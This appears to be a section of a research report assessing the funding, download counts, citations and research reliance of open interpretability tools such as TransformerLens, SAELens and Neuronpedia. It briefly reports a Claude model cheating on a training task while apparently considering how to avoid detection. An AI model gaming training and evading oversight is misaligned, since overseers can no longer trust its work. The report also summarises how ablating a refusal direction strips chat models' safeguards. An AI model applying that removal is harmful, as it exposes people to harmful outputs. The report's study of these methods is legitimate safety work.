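With $500,000, Lin could have handed more of the work to contractors. His appeal gives the year as February 2023 to February 2024, but he wrote it in February 2024 and must have meant the following year. A few days before the appeal, he had also applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, whose grant ended the immediate crisis. He later closed the public appeal because it no longer reflected his situation. The $250,000 should therefore not be counted as income, although it is the most prominent number on the page.

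The appeal mentions Bloom as a collaborator but no organisation. According to Neuronpedia, Decode Research was operating the site by January 2025, so Lin and his colleagues probably set it up between the appeal and that date. The site and SAELens had been two different people's projects, but SAELens also moved to Decode Research, which now holds its code on GitHub.

Decode stayed small, and an early application lists three people: Bloom, Lin and Curt Tigges. In *decode research compute for generating dashboards*, Lin requested computing power to produce 40 million feature pages for Gemma Scope, with automatic labels. About a fifth of the pages were already done. Lin had at first kept the description short in case Google DeepMind objected to the details, but expanded it after Chen asked for more transparency.

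Nanda had suggested this application too, and wrote that he expected to fund at least part of it. His Manifund ledger shows no payment under that name. His comment is evidence only that he intended to contribute. Someone else may have paid, or the money may have arrived by another route.

Decode then lost most of its research expertise. Bloom left and now leads work on model transparency at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Tigges also left, and Nanda wrote on Manifund that he was sad about this because Tigges was the main member with a research background. Nanda admired Lin's engineering but thought Decode also needed someone who knew the research well.

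He therefore asked David Chanin to apply for money to work on SAELens, and funded the request in full. Chanin had worked on feature absorption, a fault in which a sparse autoencoder's general feature fails to turn on because a more specific feature turns on instead. Bloom had mentored that project, so this handover also involved people who already knew each other.

The $6,800 for Chanin was small compared with Nanda's other grants. Nanda had given $55,000 to one four-to-six-month project to improve sparse autoencoders. His two grants for maintaining libraries, one for TransformerLens and one for SAELens, totaled $19,800.

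In an application for a later project, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom reported that projects associated with Bloom had received more than $500,000 through Decode Research and Neuronpedia in the previous twelve months. The itemised payments and awards to Neuronpedia and SAELens in the table total $34,300 over about two years, so most of the money clearly came through grants whose amounts are not in the table.

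We know some of Neuronpedia's funders, but not how much each gave. When Lin released its code in March 2025, he thanked the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, OpenAI's Superalignment team and AISTOF, a fund for AI safety projects. The site's current list of supporters also includes Open Philanthropy, Anthropic and others. Support from a company such as Anthropic might be cash, computing or staff time, and Neuronpedia does not distinguish between them.

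Grants have kept Neuronpedia running, though the exact amounts are uncertain. The site published six substantial updates between January and August 2026, more than in all of 2025.

### Unpaid work, computing and abandoned projects

Grant lists record only the work that someone funded. They omit the weeks Lin spent building before the first $2,500 and the period when he covered the site's costs himself. They also omit the work of most of the people whose pull requests were waiting for Meyer. One supporter of the 2025 appeal said Meyer also volunteered his time to answer users' questions on Slack. The lists include stipends for people Nanda and Bloom mentored, but not the hours Nanda and Bloom spent mentoring them.

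Spending on computing is also hard to count, because support given as cluster access or computing credit leaves no dollar figure. Bloom told his donors that he would prefer access to a cluster, or a line of credit that he could spend only on computing, because being handed a large sum was stressful. The amount needed also varies widely with the task. Clarke and colleagues wanted $400 for computing in a minimum budget of $6,400, because they mostly planned to analyse existing autoencoders. For Gemma Scope's dashboards, Lin expected to spend the entire grant on computing and automatic labels.

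The most serious gap in the records concerns tools that never caught on. In January 2022 Smith received $40,000 for language-model tools to aid alignment research. Zhang and colleagues later reviewed his funding and praised his work on sparse autoencoders, but did not say what became of the tools. Longterm Wiki (2026) lists a six-month stipend from the same fund for Sviatoslav Chalnev to do interpretability research and build open-source software for it. These entries record what each person planned to do, but not whether anyone else used the result.

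Confidential grants make failed projects harder to count. In the eleven months to March 2024, 25 of the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees asked to remain anonymous and another 13 asked for no public report. Together they received about $1.3 million, some of which may have paid for interpretability software, successful or not. Without a list of the failures, nobody can work out how many grants of this size it takes to produce a tool like SAELens.

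## Counts of downloads, code dependencies and citations

Package indexes and code-hosting sites count activity automatically, so there is plenty of data on the tools that became popular. At the end of April 2026, DepScope, a website that tracks software packages, put TransformerLens at 19,350 downloads a week. It put SAELens, listed as *sae-lens*, at 18,241 at about the same time, and nnsight, the nearest comparable library, at 6,807.

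The other common measures are stars and forks on GitHub, where all of these projects keep their code. A star is a bookmark, and a fork is a copy of the code under another user's account. The table gives the most recent figures available, though some are old.

| | TransformerLens | SAELens | Neuronpedia | nnsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads per week, spring 2026 | 19,350 | 18,241 | no figure | 6,807 |
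| Stars | 2,593 (undated) | 1,220 (early 2026) | 1,179 (2026) | 626 (August 2025) |
| Forks | 273 (September 2024) | 127 (December 2024) | no figure | 36 (October 2024) |
| Public repositories that depend on it | over 500 (a 2025 claim) | no figure | no figure | no reliable figure |
| Scholarly citations | no reliable total | no reliable total | no reliable total | no reliable total |

### Downloads

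Most people install Python libraries from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public store. Its public log has one entry for each download, according to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*. Programs as well as people can create these entries. Many projects run automated tests on a blank machine whenever someone proposes a change, and each machine may download the library again. A project that tests twenty changes a week on four versions of Python could therefore add 80 downloads a week without gaining a user. Online notebooks have a similar effect, since a student who opens a new one every evening may install the library each time.

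Other practices lower the count. Installers keep a local copy of packages they have already downloaded, and a laboratory can share one copy among all its staff. Some early users of TransformerLens installed it directly from GitHub, as a tutorial by StefanHex instructed, which leaves no entry in PyPI's log. *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* also warns that a project's download count doesn't necessarily indicate its quality.

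Download counts also depend on the tracker. According to *PyPI in the face*, a talk about download statistics, Pepy gives higher numbers than PyPI Stats, which can leave out downloads by mirrors (servers that copy the whole index). DepScope publishes a single total for each package, so its figures are better for comparing libraries than for estimating how many people use one.

Even that comparison may favour libraries with many releases. On Pepy, the most popular release of torchlens, another library for extracting activations, accounted for only 2.8 per cent of a recent quarter's downloads. The usual install command fetches the newest release, so we would expect downloads by people to be concentrated on it. The wide spread suggests that programs were also downloading old releases, although frequent updates would spread downloads out too. DepScope listed 239 releases for SAELens, 118 for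 nnsight and 63 for TransformerLens. If such programs make up much of the traffic, SAELens has far fewer users than its download total suggests.

The figures for TransformerLens and SAELens also overlap, because SAELens requires TransformerLens. Someone who installs SAELens on a new machine downloads both, so adding the two totals would count that person twice. If every SAELens download had included a TransformerLens download, only about 1,100 of the 19,350 TransformerLens downloads would have come from anywhere else. The true number is surely higher, since a program that copies SAELens's files doesn't install the packages SAELens requires. DepScope's figures don't show how many people chose TransformerLens for its own sake.

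The growth in downloads is clearer than their absolute number. In mid-2024, SAELens had 2,577 downloads a month (Ecosyste.ms, *sae-lens*) and nnsight had 2,970 (Ecosyste.ms, *nnsight*). DepScope's weekly figures for spring 2026 work out at about 79,000 a month for SAELens and 29,500 for nnsight, increases of roughly thirtyfold and tenfold. These multiples are rough because the two trackers may count differently and SAELens had many new releases in between, but only a very large distortion could account for all of the growth.

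### Stars and forks

People can star a project with one click, without installing it. A star records that someone found the project interesting at some point. Few people later remove their stars, so the total mostly goes up even if everyone stops using the software.

Libraries with similar numbers of GitHub stars can have very different numbers of downloads. In about April 2025, Ecosyste.ms' *pypi.org "sparse-autoencoders" keyword* listed SAELens with 16,800 downloads in a month and 313 stars, and dictionary-learning, another library for training sparse autoencoders, with 194 downloads and 253 stars. Dictionary-learning had been on PyPI for only two months, and its users had probably been copying the code from GitHub, which PyPI downloads don't count.

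The count of 313 stars was also out of date. Snyk's *sae-lens* had already listed 484 stars in December 2024, for an earlier release of SAELens. Trackers store their counts and refresh them irregularly, so comparing two projects' stars is risky even when both counts appear on the same page.

The latest count for TransformerLens is probably also out of date. The library had 954 stars in May 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *neelnanda-io/transformerlens*, and 1,418 four months later, according to Snyk, a gain of about 116 a month. SourcePulse's *TransformerLens by TransformerLensOrg* gives a total of 2,593 and a gain of 115 in the latest month, so the pace had hardly changed. At that rate, TransformerLens would have passed 3,000 stars before the end of 2025. The page also still lists Meyer as maintainer, which suggests the count was made before he stepped back in early 2026.

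TransformerLens had between three and four times as many stars as nnsight in the counts closest in date. It had 1,418 in September 2024, and Ecosyste.ms recorded 388 for nnsight a month later. By August 2025, SourcePulse listed a rounded 2,000 for TransformerLens and 626 for nnsight. However, TransformerLens had been accumulating stars for over a year longer.

Forking a project takes slightly more commitment than starring it. People usually fork a project to change it, for their own use or to contribute the change back. In late 2024 SAELens had about 26 forks for every 100 stars, TransformerLens 19 and nnsight 9. Users of SAELens and TransformerLens were apparently more inclined to work on the code, which is consistent with the 50 and 90 people who had contributed to those projects. However, students also fork projects to keep their own copy, and many forks are never changed.

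Stars are a poor measure of Neuronpedia's use because most of its users visit a website and have no reason to look at the code. SourcePulse's *neuronpedia by hijohnnylin* lists 1,179 stars, about as many as the 1,220 in its *SAELens by decoderesearch*, but this doesn't show that the two have similar numbers of users. SourcePulse also shows Neuronpedia gaining only one star in a month when developers were still submitting changes, which looks more like a stalled counter than a sharp drop in interest. Visitor numbers would be much better evidence, but Lin has published only scattered figures for activity on the site, such as the number of API requests on its record day.

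### Dependent repositories

Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali, who supported Meyer's 2025 funding appeal, wrote on Manifund that over 500 public repositories (project code folders on sites such as GitHub) relied on TransformerLens. He said their creators included Meta, Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research. Ali gave no source for the number, which remains unverified. It may have come from GitHub's "used by" tab, which lists repositories whose files declare that they need a given library.

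Hugging Face's *transformers metrics* lists the dependents of a much larger library, the company's own Transformers. The list contains 27,067 repositories but only 823 packages, which other people can install in turn. Of the repositories, 140 had more than 1,000 stars, or about one in 200. Most dependents of a popular library are small projects, and some are experiments that nobody else has looked at.

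A repository can also end up on such a list by accident. Ecosyste.ms' *Package Usage* lists a repository described as "not functional, for code sample only" among those using tuned-lens, another interpretability library. It was included because an experiment-logging program had twice saved a list of every package on the owner's machine. The same could easily happen with TransformerLens. Installing SAELens also installs TransformerLens, so a saved list would name both even if the project's own code never called either.

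Coursework also inflates the count. The ARENA course teaches interpretability with TransformerLens, so a student who publishes the exercises adds a repository without doing new research. On the other hand, the count excludes private code and many notebooks that install the library in their first line instead of declaring it in a separate file. The number of research projects that used TransformerLens could therefore be well below 500 or above it. Still, if Ali's figure is even roughly right, the library had spread well beyond Nanda's own circle.

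Ecosyste.ms's counts don't allow a fair comparison with nnsight, because the index evidently missed some dependent repositories. In mid-2024, the index found two packages that depended on nnsight but only one repository, and packages normally have repositories of their own.

### Citations

Citations ought to be the most direct evidence that researchers use a tool, but research articles often mention software without formally citing it. *Best practices in software citation* (Van-Lane, Broekgaarden and colleagues, 2026) reports that a manual check of 90 biology articles found formal citations for only 31 to 43 per cent of software mentions. Larger studies found 16 to 25 per cent. These rates probably overstate how often users cite software, because the studies could not count software that an article used but never mentioned.

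If interpretability papers cited software the way biology papers do, 100 formal citations of TransformerLens would correspond to between 230 and 625 mentions, but nobody has shown that they do. Interpretability is a younger field than biology and its researchers often write software themselves, which might make them more careful about crediting it.

*Improving Software Citation and Credit* (2015) gives examples from astronomy. The paper describing DAOPHOT, a program for measuring the brightness of stars, had 4,035 citations, and another 3,061 papers mentioned the program without citing that paper. About 22,000 papers mentioned the VLA, a large radio telescope, but only 68 formally acknowledged one of the two main packages for analysing its data, and 59 acknowledged the other.

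Interviews can reveal software that even a search for mentions would miss. *The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software* (2026) describes how Howison and Herbsleb used 28 interviews to trace the software behind three scientific papers. They found essential programs that researchers used routinely but never cited, including a software collection that served more than 140 laboratories. They concluded that citation searches alone were not a valid way to measure a program's impact, and wanted researchers to examine code repositories directly.

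Citations of TransformerLens and SAELens are especially hard to count because users are asked to cite a code repository rather than a paper, and citation indexes work best with papers. Van-Lane and colleagues report that 84 to 89 per cent of formal software citations point to an article instead of the software itself. A TransformerLens user might cite one of Nanda's research papers, and it would be hard to tell that citation from one that concerned only his findings.

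The requested citation for TransformerLens names only Nanda and Bloom, with the year 2022 and no version number. It doesn't credit Meyer or Larson for the years of maintenance that followed. Because version 3 no longer alters a model's weights by default, readers can't tell from a citation of "TransformerLens, 2022" alone which set of activations a paper studied. The requested citation for SAELens credits Bloom, Tigges, Duong and Chanin, but it also omits the version.

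TransformerLens's documentation has a gallery of research done with the library, which avoids the citation problem but is far from representative. Its main section lists eight works, all from 2023, and Nanda wrote or co-wrote five of them. The gallery shows that TransformerLens could support published research within about a year of its release. It is weak evidence of how many researchers unconnected to Nanda adopted the library, or of anything that happened later.

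### Four levels of reliance

None of these counts distinguishes a passing mention from a result that the tool made possible. Van-Lane and colleagues suggest that tracking whether a project used, mentioned, built on or extended a piece of software might be more informative than adding up citations. For the question of how much research depended on these tools, four tests are more useful:

1. Citation: the paper cites the tool.
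2. Code dependency: the paper's code must load the tool to run.
3. Main result: the authors produced their central finding with the tool.
4. No ready substitute: no other available tool could have done the job at the time without the authors first building it.

A paper can cite a tool that its code doesn't depend on. For example, *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) cites TransformerLens as an alternative approach, but the package runs on nnsight. Researchers can also use a library and forget to cite it.

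A project can also load a library that contributes very little to the result. *TDHook* (2025) presents a new interpretability library and lists the software behind it in unusual detail. Its developers checked one part of the library against nnsight, so the paper cites nnsight and the test code loads it. TDHook itself would still work without nnsight, but not without PyTorch, the framework it is built on.

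Bloom published both a write-up and the code for his early study of decision transformers, which makes it a good case for testing reliance on TransformerLens. According to TransformerLens's gallery, his scripts train the models, then use the library to view activations, attribute the output to parts of the model, and remove (ablate) parts to see what changes.

The scripts pass the code dependency test because the analysis calls TransformerLens directly. They also pass the main result test because Bloom claimed to have found circuits in the model, and his evidence came from attribution and ablation. If he had claimed only that the model played its game well, the training code would have been enough and the library would have been incidental. A reference in the write-up would settle the citation test but add little, since the code already shows what the library did.

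Nanda created the TransformerLens repository in August 2022, and Bloom had found circuits by February 2023, when the Long-Term Future Fund backed him. He couldn't have used nnsight instead, because it was first released in late 2023. Captum, a general library for explaining PyTorch models, had existed since about 2020 and could do attribution, but it wasn't designed around the internal parts of a transformer. Bloom could also have attached hooks by hand, as earlier researchers did according to *nnterp*, since he was training his own small models and had full control of the code.

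TransformerLens therefore only partly passes the last test. No other available tool offered all of its functions, but a competent programmer could have assembled enough of them to do this study. We can't tell from the code how much that would have delayed him, or whether he would have bothered.

### The missing survey

No published survey appears to have counted how many interpretability papers use each software tool. The closest is a review by Sawant and Krejčí (2026), *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*. They recorded each study's model architecture, technique and scale, and whether an open implementation existed, but not which library it used. Their description of TransformerLens as a key practical tool for experiments on circuits is therefore an informed opinion.

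A sampling study could fill the gap without much money. The researchers would first list interpretability papers from 2022 to 2026, including forum posts, where much of this work first appeared. They would draw 400 at random, 80 from each year. Two people would then read each paper and its code separately, apply the four tests, and compare their answers. If a proportion $p$ of the sample passes a test, the margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is about

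$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $n = 400$ and $p = 0.5$, the 95% margin of error is about five percentage points. For a single year's 80 papers it is eleven points, so only a large shift from TransformerLens to nnsight would be detectable.

Language models could extend the count to thousands of papers. *Position* (2026) used one to identify which machine-learning papers came with released code. Its researchers adjusted their instructions until the model's answers matched a human reading of 100 random papers, then used them on 55,377 papers. They noticed that the model tended to slightly overcount papers with code, but they lacked the resources to hand-check the large sample needed for proper error bars. A study of interpretability software should keep some hand-checked papers out of the tuning and use them only to measure errors.

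Missing code would be a bigger problem than sampling error. *Position* reports that only 946 of the 2,701 papers accepted at the most recent edition of one conference had public training code. Suppose that 40 per cent of interpretability papers have no public code, and that half of the rest load TransformerLens. The true share of papers that load it could then be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent. To narrow that range, the researchers would have to ask the authors who did not publish their code.

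In any case, they would need to ask all the authors what they would have used instead and how much longer the work would have taken. A dated list of alternatives would help check the answers, since people may forget which tools existed when they started.

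## Use by laboratories, institutes and training programmes

There is no survey of reliance on these tools, so the best evidence is researchers' own descriptions of the software they used in their projects. Laboratories have mostly used their own code to train their models and make their discoveries, then used the independent tools to share the results with other researchers. The clearest exception is an open library for tracing circuits, which runs on TransformerLens by default.

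### Gemma Scope

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in the summer of 2024 because few researchers outside industry could afford to train a full set of sparse autoencoders themselves. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes autoencoders for every layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models and a few layers of the largest. Each layer of the smaller models has separate autoencoders for its attention heads, its MLP and the residual stream. The main release has more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million features in total. There are more than 2,000 autoencoders if we count versions that differ only in sparsity.

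Training DeepMind's autoencoders took over a fifth of the computing used to train GPT-3 and about 22,500 terabytes of disk space. The activations for one location in one layer of the nine-billion-parameter model took up about 110 terabytes, about 120 times what Bloom's 300 million tokens of GPT-2 activations would need. DeepMind stored the activations so it could train many autoencoders on the same data. It estimated that storing them for 10 to 100 days cost at most a tenth as much as computing them again.

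An autoencoder with 131,000 features could process a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPU chips. At that speed, eight billion tokens take about a day. The chips were fast enough that reading the data became a bottleneck, so the team wrote servers that read each layer's activations from disk once and passed them to several training runs.

DeepMind used its own software for all of this. Tom Lieberum and Vikrant Varma designed the training code, which relied on an interpretability codebase that János Kramár had mostly written. Kramár also wrote Mishax, a library that adapted the code to the newest Gemma models. Nanda coordinated the launch and wrote the paper's list of open problems, but his team did not train the autoencoders with the library he had created two years earlier.

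Bloom, Lin and Tigges made an interactive demo of Gemma Scope on Neuronpedia, built the feature dashboards and helped with teaching materials. In its retrospective, Manifund credits its funding with Bloom's work on Gemma Scope, and these contributions are what it can fairly claim. The autoencoders themselves reach only the first of the four levels of reliance, citation, while the demo also has a code dependency because it is a page on Neuronpedia. DeepMind's engineers could certainly have built a feature browser, but Lin's existing work saved them the time.

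Gemma Scope also drew on research done partly outside DeepMind. Its attention autoencoders take the heads' outputs as input before the layer's final matrix combines them, and for this choice the paper cites work by Kissane, Krzyzanowski, Bloom, Conmy and Nanda. Of these, Conmy and Nanda worked at DeepMind. Searching DeepMind's code for SAELens would not reveal this contribution from Bloom.

### Gemma Scope 2

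Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025 and called it, to its knowledge, the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI laboratory. DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data for it, roughly five times as much as for the first Gemma Scope, and trained more than a trillion parameters. The release covers the base and chat versions of Gemma 3 in five sizes. It adds transcoders for every layer, as well as crosscoders and other models that span several layers.

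*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports adapting the training code from the first release. Callum McDougall, who led the project, also wrote the feature visualisations and the automated tests of whether features were interpretable. He had earlier written the display code that SAELens credited to him, so any comparison between the laboratory's tools and the independent ones includes his work on both sides. The paper thanks Bloom, Lin and Tigges for the same kinds of help as before, and for displaying circuit graphs made with the new transcoders.

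DeepMind published on 19 December without waiting for Neuronpedia to be complete, which is good evidence that the release did not depend on the site. In late January, Chanin and colleagues were still uploading dashboards and labels for some of the models, and they expected to finish by 14 February. People who wanted to look up a feature in one of those models without running code therefore had to wait about eight weeks after the release, if Neuronpedia met its date.

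The Hugging Face landing page for Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* weights carries a tag for SAELens, a library that visitors can use with the files. The library saves them some work, but DeepMind did not need it for training.

In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the Google DeepMind team wrote that it had lowered the priority of fundamental research on tools like SAEs, but hoped the release would still be useful to others.

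### The circuit-tracing library

Nanda's TransformerLens played a much larger part in the software behind the circuit graphs on Lin's website, Neuronpedia. Anthropic had introduced the circuit-tracing method with studies of its own models. On 29 May 2025 it released circuit-tracer, an open library that applied the method to models anyone could download. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library as Anthropic Fellows, in a programme that pairs researchers with mentors from the company. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) credits the Neuronpedia integration to Decode Research, led by Lin and Tigges. The graphs for Google's Gemma model used transcoders from Gemma Scope, also made by Google.

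*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) combines a model with its transcoders. By default, the combined model is a subclass of TransformerLens's `HookedTransformer`, so it inherits that class's functions and adds some of its own. Researchers can therefore use ordinary TransformerLens hooks on it.

For each prompt, the software takes the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if those already account for 95 per cent of the probability, and works backwards to find which features contributed to them. It holds the attention weights and LayerNorm's divisors fixed because changing one feature can otherwise change where a head attends or how LayerNorm rescales the residual stream, and the contributions would not simply add up. With these fixed and transcoders in place of the MLPs, each feature's input is the sum of contributions from earlier features, the input tokens and the transcoders'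 errors.

This way, the calculation takes much less computation. Some earlier software measured a feature's importance by setting it to zero and rerunning the model, once for every active feature. With this method, one backward pass from a feature gives the exact contribution of everything that feeds into it, as long as the frozen values stay fixed. TransformerLens already had hook points at the attention weights and LayerNorm's divisors, so Hanna and Piotrowski did not have to find them separately in each family of models.

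They tested the library by repeating one of Anthropic's findings on Gemma 2 2B. They gave the model the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and found features for Texas in the graph. A second prompt, with Oakland in place of Dallas, gave them features for California. They then ran the Dallas prompt again, multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original value. The most likely next word changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento":

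| Next word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 44.1% | 8.7% |
| Sacramento | not in the top five | 30.3% |

This supports the idea that the model first works out the state and then its capital. The changes were very large, though, and the experiment doesn't show that smaller ones would have had the same effect. In a second test, they suppressed features for Spanish while the model was completing a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan, and it continued in English.

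The library clearly reaches the third level because its default version needs TransformerLens to run, and the main result, a working public tool, was built on TransformerLens. Hanna and colleagues call TransformerLens and three other libraries "foundational" to the effort to make interpretability more accessible.

It does not reach the fourth level, because the library now contains a substitute for TransformerLens. Its second backend (the part that runs the model and exposes its activations) uses nnsight and supports all language models on Hugging Face. This backend is slower and still experimental, and it can't save memory by moving parts of the model off the graphics processor. A later description of the package, *circuit-tracer*, still lists TransformerLens as the default but lists nnsight as required for Gemma 3. Neuronpedia used the nnsight backend when it began offering graphs for Gemma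 3 in January 2026.

The method would also have become public without TransformerLens. No public implementation existed when Hanna and Piotrowski started, but EleutherAI released one at about the same time. They probably released their version sooner because they used TransformerLens, though they published no estimate of how much sooner.

Neuronpedia made the graphs easier to produce and share. Visitors could type in a prompt, get a graph with ready-made labels for its features, and save it as a link. The library can also display graphs on the user's own computer, through an interface that Anthropic designed for its research, and the smallest models run in free online notebooks. Neuronpedia was therefore most useful to people who did not want to write code.

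In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, published replications and extensions of the method on Neuronpedia. Lin, Tigges, Nanda and McGrath were among them. In April 2026, Neuronpedia announced that circuit-tracer could load a set of transcoders from a team at Meta, and that the site had a viewer for an OpenAI model with unusually few connections. Large companies' work had come to appear widely on the site, but this does not show that any of them needed the site to do that work.

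### Anthropic's 2026 releases

Anthropic put four more pieces of research on Neuronpedia between January and July 2026. The first was the Assistant Axis, a way to monitor how far a model has drifted from its usual character as a helpful assistant. The researchers could also limit the drift by capping the relevant activations. Neuronpedia's demo showed an ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama model beside a capped one and let visitors try to push both into harmful or flattering replies. Lin said the capped version was "not unbreakable of course" and invited people to break it.

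Few visitors could have run a model of that size themselves, so the demo let outsiders look for failures that Anthropic's researchers might have missed. This contributed to safety research, even though it came after the main result.

Neuronpedia added natural language autoencoders in May, offering two pairs of models trained by Anthropic, one for Gemma 3 27B and one for Llama 3.3 70B. By default, Lin and Chanin allowed each user 120 requests an hour of up to 16 tokens each, or at most 1,920 tokens an hour. That was enough to study some short conversations but too few for a large experiment. Researchers who needed more could ask for a higher limit or train their own autoencoders with Anthropic's open code.

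The attention-head viewer and the Jacobian lens also came from Anthropic's research. According to *jacobian lens*, a page on Hugging Face, the ready-made lenses for open models were trained with Anthropic's library. Neuronpedia needed that code to offer these lenses, but Anthropic could have published its findings without the site.

In all four, Neuronpedia let people try the methods on open models. The demos' code depends on the site, but none of the main results do. If Neuronpedia had closed in 2025, Anthropic would have had to build its own demos, find another host or publish only the code. Publishing only the code would have shut out most people without a large graphics processor.

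### A study of refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues used TransformerLens at an earlier stage of their research. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), they studied how 13 open chat models decline harmful requests. For each model, they computed the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. They did this at different layers and positions to get several candidate directions, then chose the one that worked best.

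They then removed that direction from the residual stream throughout the model. If $r$ is the direction, scaled to length one, the new activation is

$$x' = x - (r \cdot x)\,r$$

With invented numbers, if $r = (0.6,\ 0.8)$ and $x = (2,\ 1)$, the dot product is 2, so $x' = (2,\ 1) - (1.2,\ 1.6) = (0.8,\ -0.6)$, which has no component along $r$. With that component removed, the models mostly complied with harmful requests. Adding the direction instead made them refuse harmless ones. This matters for safety because anyone with a model's weights can remove the direction permanently and cheaply.

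The researchers credit TransformerLens for their exploratory work, and Hugging Face's library, PyTorch and vLLM for the final experiments. The paper therefore passes the citation test. The code for the main results does not depend on TransformerLens, but the project also released a short demonstration that does.

That classification may understate TransformerLens's contribution. In the exploratory stage, researchers try many ideas that fail, and software that reduces each attempt to a few lines lets them try more. Once they know which direction to remove and where, a few PyTorch hooks are enough, and these run more easily on a wide range of models. We can't tell from the published code whether the researchers would have found the direction without TransformerLens, or how much longer it would have taken.

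### Teaching

McDougall gave the strongest testimony about teaching. When Meyer sought funding in 2025, McDougall wrote on Manifund that TransformerLens had been "invaluable to the creation of ARENA" and to many people he knew, including himself. He was supporting the appeal and so had reason to be generous, but he had also written much of ARENA's material and was well placed to know what the course needed.

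TransformerLens saves students time on the course. A beginner who wants to find an induction head has to understand attention, choose a suitable test and interpret the result. Without the library, they would also have to write hooks by hand, which teaches them little about how the model works. McDougall could have run the course without TransformerLens by writing helper code for a single small model, but he would have had to maintain that code himself, and students would have learned a tool that nobody else used.

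ARENA also teaches with the laboratories' releases. Google DeepMind said the course would replace the autoencoders from the first Gemma Scope with those from Gemma Scope 2.

Some people who learned or taught with these tools later made important contributions. Bloom took ARENA before he wrote SAELens, and McDougall went from writing the course to leading Gemma Scope 2. Neither career is strong evidence that the tools helped, because both men might have done well with other software. Measuring the course's effect would require comparing its students with similar applicants who didn't get in, and no such comparison appears to exist.

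Some newcomers moved from exercises to original research through MATS. Bloom trained his GPT-2 autoencoders there, and the refusal paper came out of a MATS project that Nanda supervised. In August 2025 Neuronpedia advertised a later round of Nanda's fellowship to people at all levels of experience, and said that many past participants had started with none. Participants have only a few months to learn the field and find a result, so a week spent on software sets them back more than it would an established team.

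Bloom's project produced a tool and a set of trained models that others used, while the refusal project produced a finding whose final code barely needed TransformerLens. In both cases the programme also supplied a mentor, a deadline and other researchers, so we can't credit the software alone. When Nanda funded Meyer's work, he wrote that open research tools were valuable for speeding up the work of people outside large organisations, but he did not claim that laboratories depended on them.

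A student may learn on TransformerLens, then join a laboratory and never use it again. Their later papers would show no dependency on its code. This kind of influence could be large, but counts of citations and repositories would exclude nearly all of it.

### Auditing Claude with in-house tools

Anthropic's most striking results with natural language autoencoders concern Claude, and there is no sign that producing them required any of the independent tools. Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, so outsiders can't load it in TransformerLens or SAELens or study its activations on Neuronpedia. The company trained the autoencoders itself and published its own training code.

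Anthropic reports using translations of model activations to investigate behaviour that the models' visible answers did not explain. When Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the translations suggested that it was thinking about how to avoid detection. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the translations helped researchers find the training data responsible.

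In a more controlled test, Anthropic gave AI agents a model that earlier training had made misaligned and had them look for the root cause. Agents with natural language autoencoders did better than those with the comparison methods. They could also succeed without seeing the training data that had caused the problem, which earlier approaches had required. This is useful because an auditor may not have that data or know which part of it to search. The auditor still has to check the translations by other means because they can be wrong.

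The method drew on earlier research by several other groups, but Neuronpedia became involved only when Anthropic wanted to share it. Visitors to the site can try the method on Gemma and Llama, but they can't repeat the experiments on Claude.

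## Experiments that test results obtained with the tools

A widely used library can still give misleading results. Researchers can check TransformerLens by comparing its outputs with the original model's, but they can't check a sparse autoencoder's features this way because nobody has a list of the language model's true features. Most of the critical experiments therefore concern autoencoders, so they are much more relevant to SAELens and Neuronpedia than to TransformerLens.

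### SAEBench

Researchers used to judge a new autoencoder design mainly by how accurately it reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. But an autoencoder with unlimited features could give every activation its own feature and reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active feature, without explaining anything.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared this measure with others and appeared at the ICML conference. The team trained over 200 autoencoders of seven designs, mostly to study Gemma 2 2B. Adam Karvonen and Can Rager were independent researchers, working in MATS with a grant from Open Philanthropy. Their co-authors included Bloom, Lin, Tigges, Chanin and Nanda, so several of the tools' makers were testing the method their tools support. The team trained the autoencoders with the dictionary-learning library rather than SAELens, and Lin built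 a browser for the results on Neuronpedia.

Several of the benchmark's eight measures use a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each entry of an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results.

| Measure | Test |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Insert the reconstruction and see how well the model still predicts text |
| Automated interpretability | Have a language model describe a feature, then use the description to predict which texts activate it |
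| Sparse probing | Classify texts by language, profession or sentiment from a few features |
| Absorption | Look for words that a first-letter feature should respond to but misses |
| RAVEL | Make the model place Paris in Japan while it still knows that Parisians speak French |
| Unlearning | Suppress features to lower the model's score on WMDP's biology questions but not on other subjects |
| Spurious correlation removal | Remove a classifier's reliance on an irrelevant attribute |
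| Targeted probe perturbation | Disable one category's features without harming the probes for other categories |

For spurious correlation removal, the researchers train a probe to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses. The probe learns gender as well as profession. They then set the features most associated with gender to zero and test the probe on a balanced group. If its accuracy rises from 60 to 81 per cent, and a probe trained properly on profession gets 95 per cent, the score is $(81 - 60)/(95 - 60) = 0.6$.

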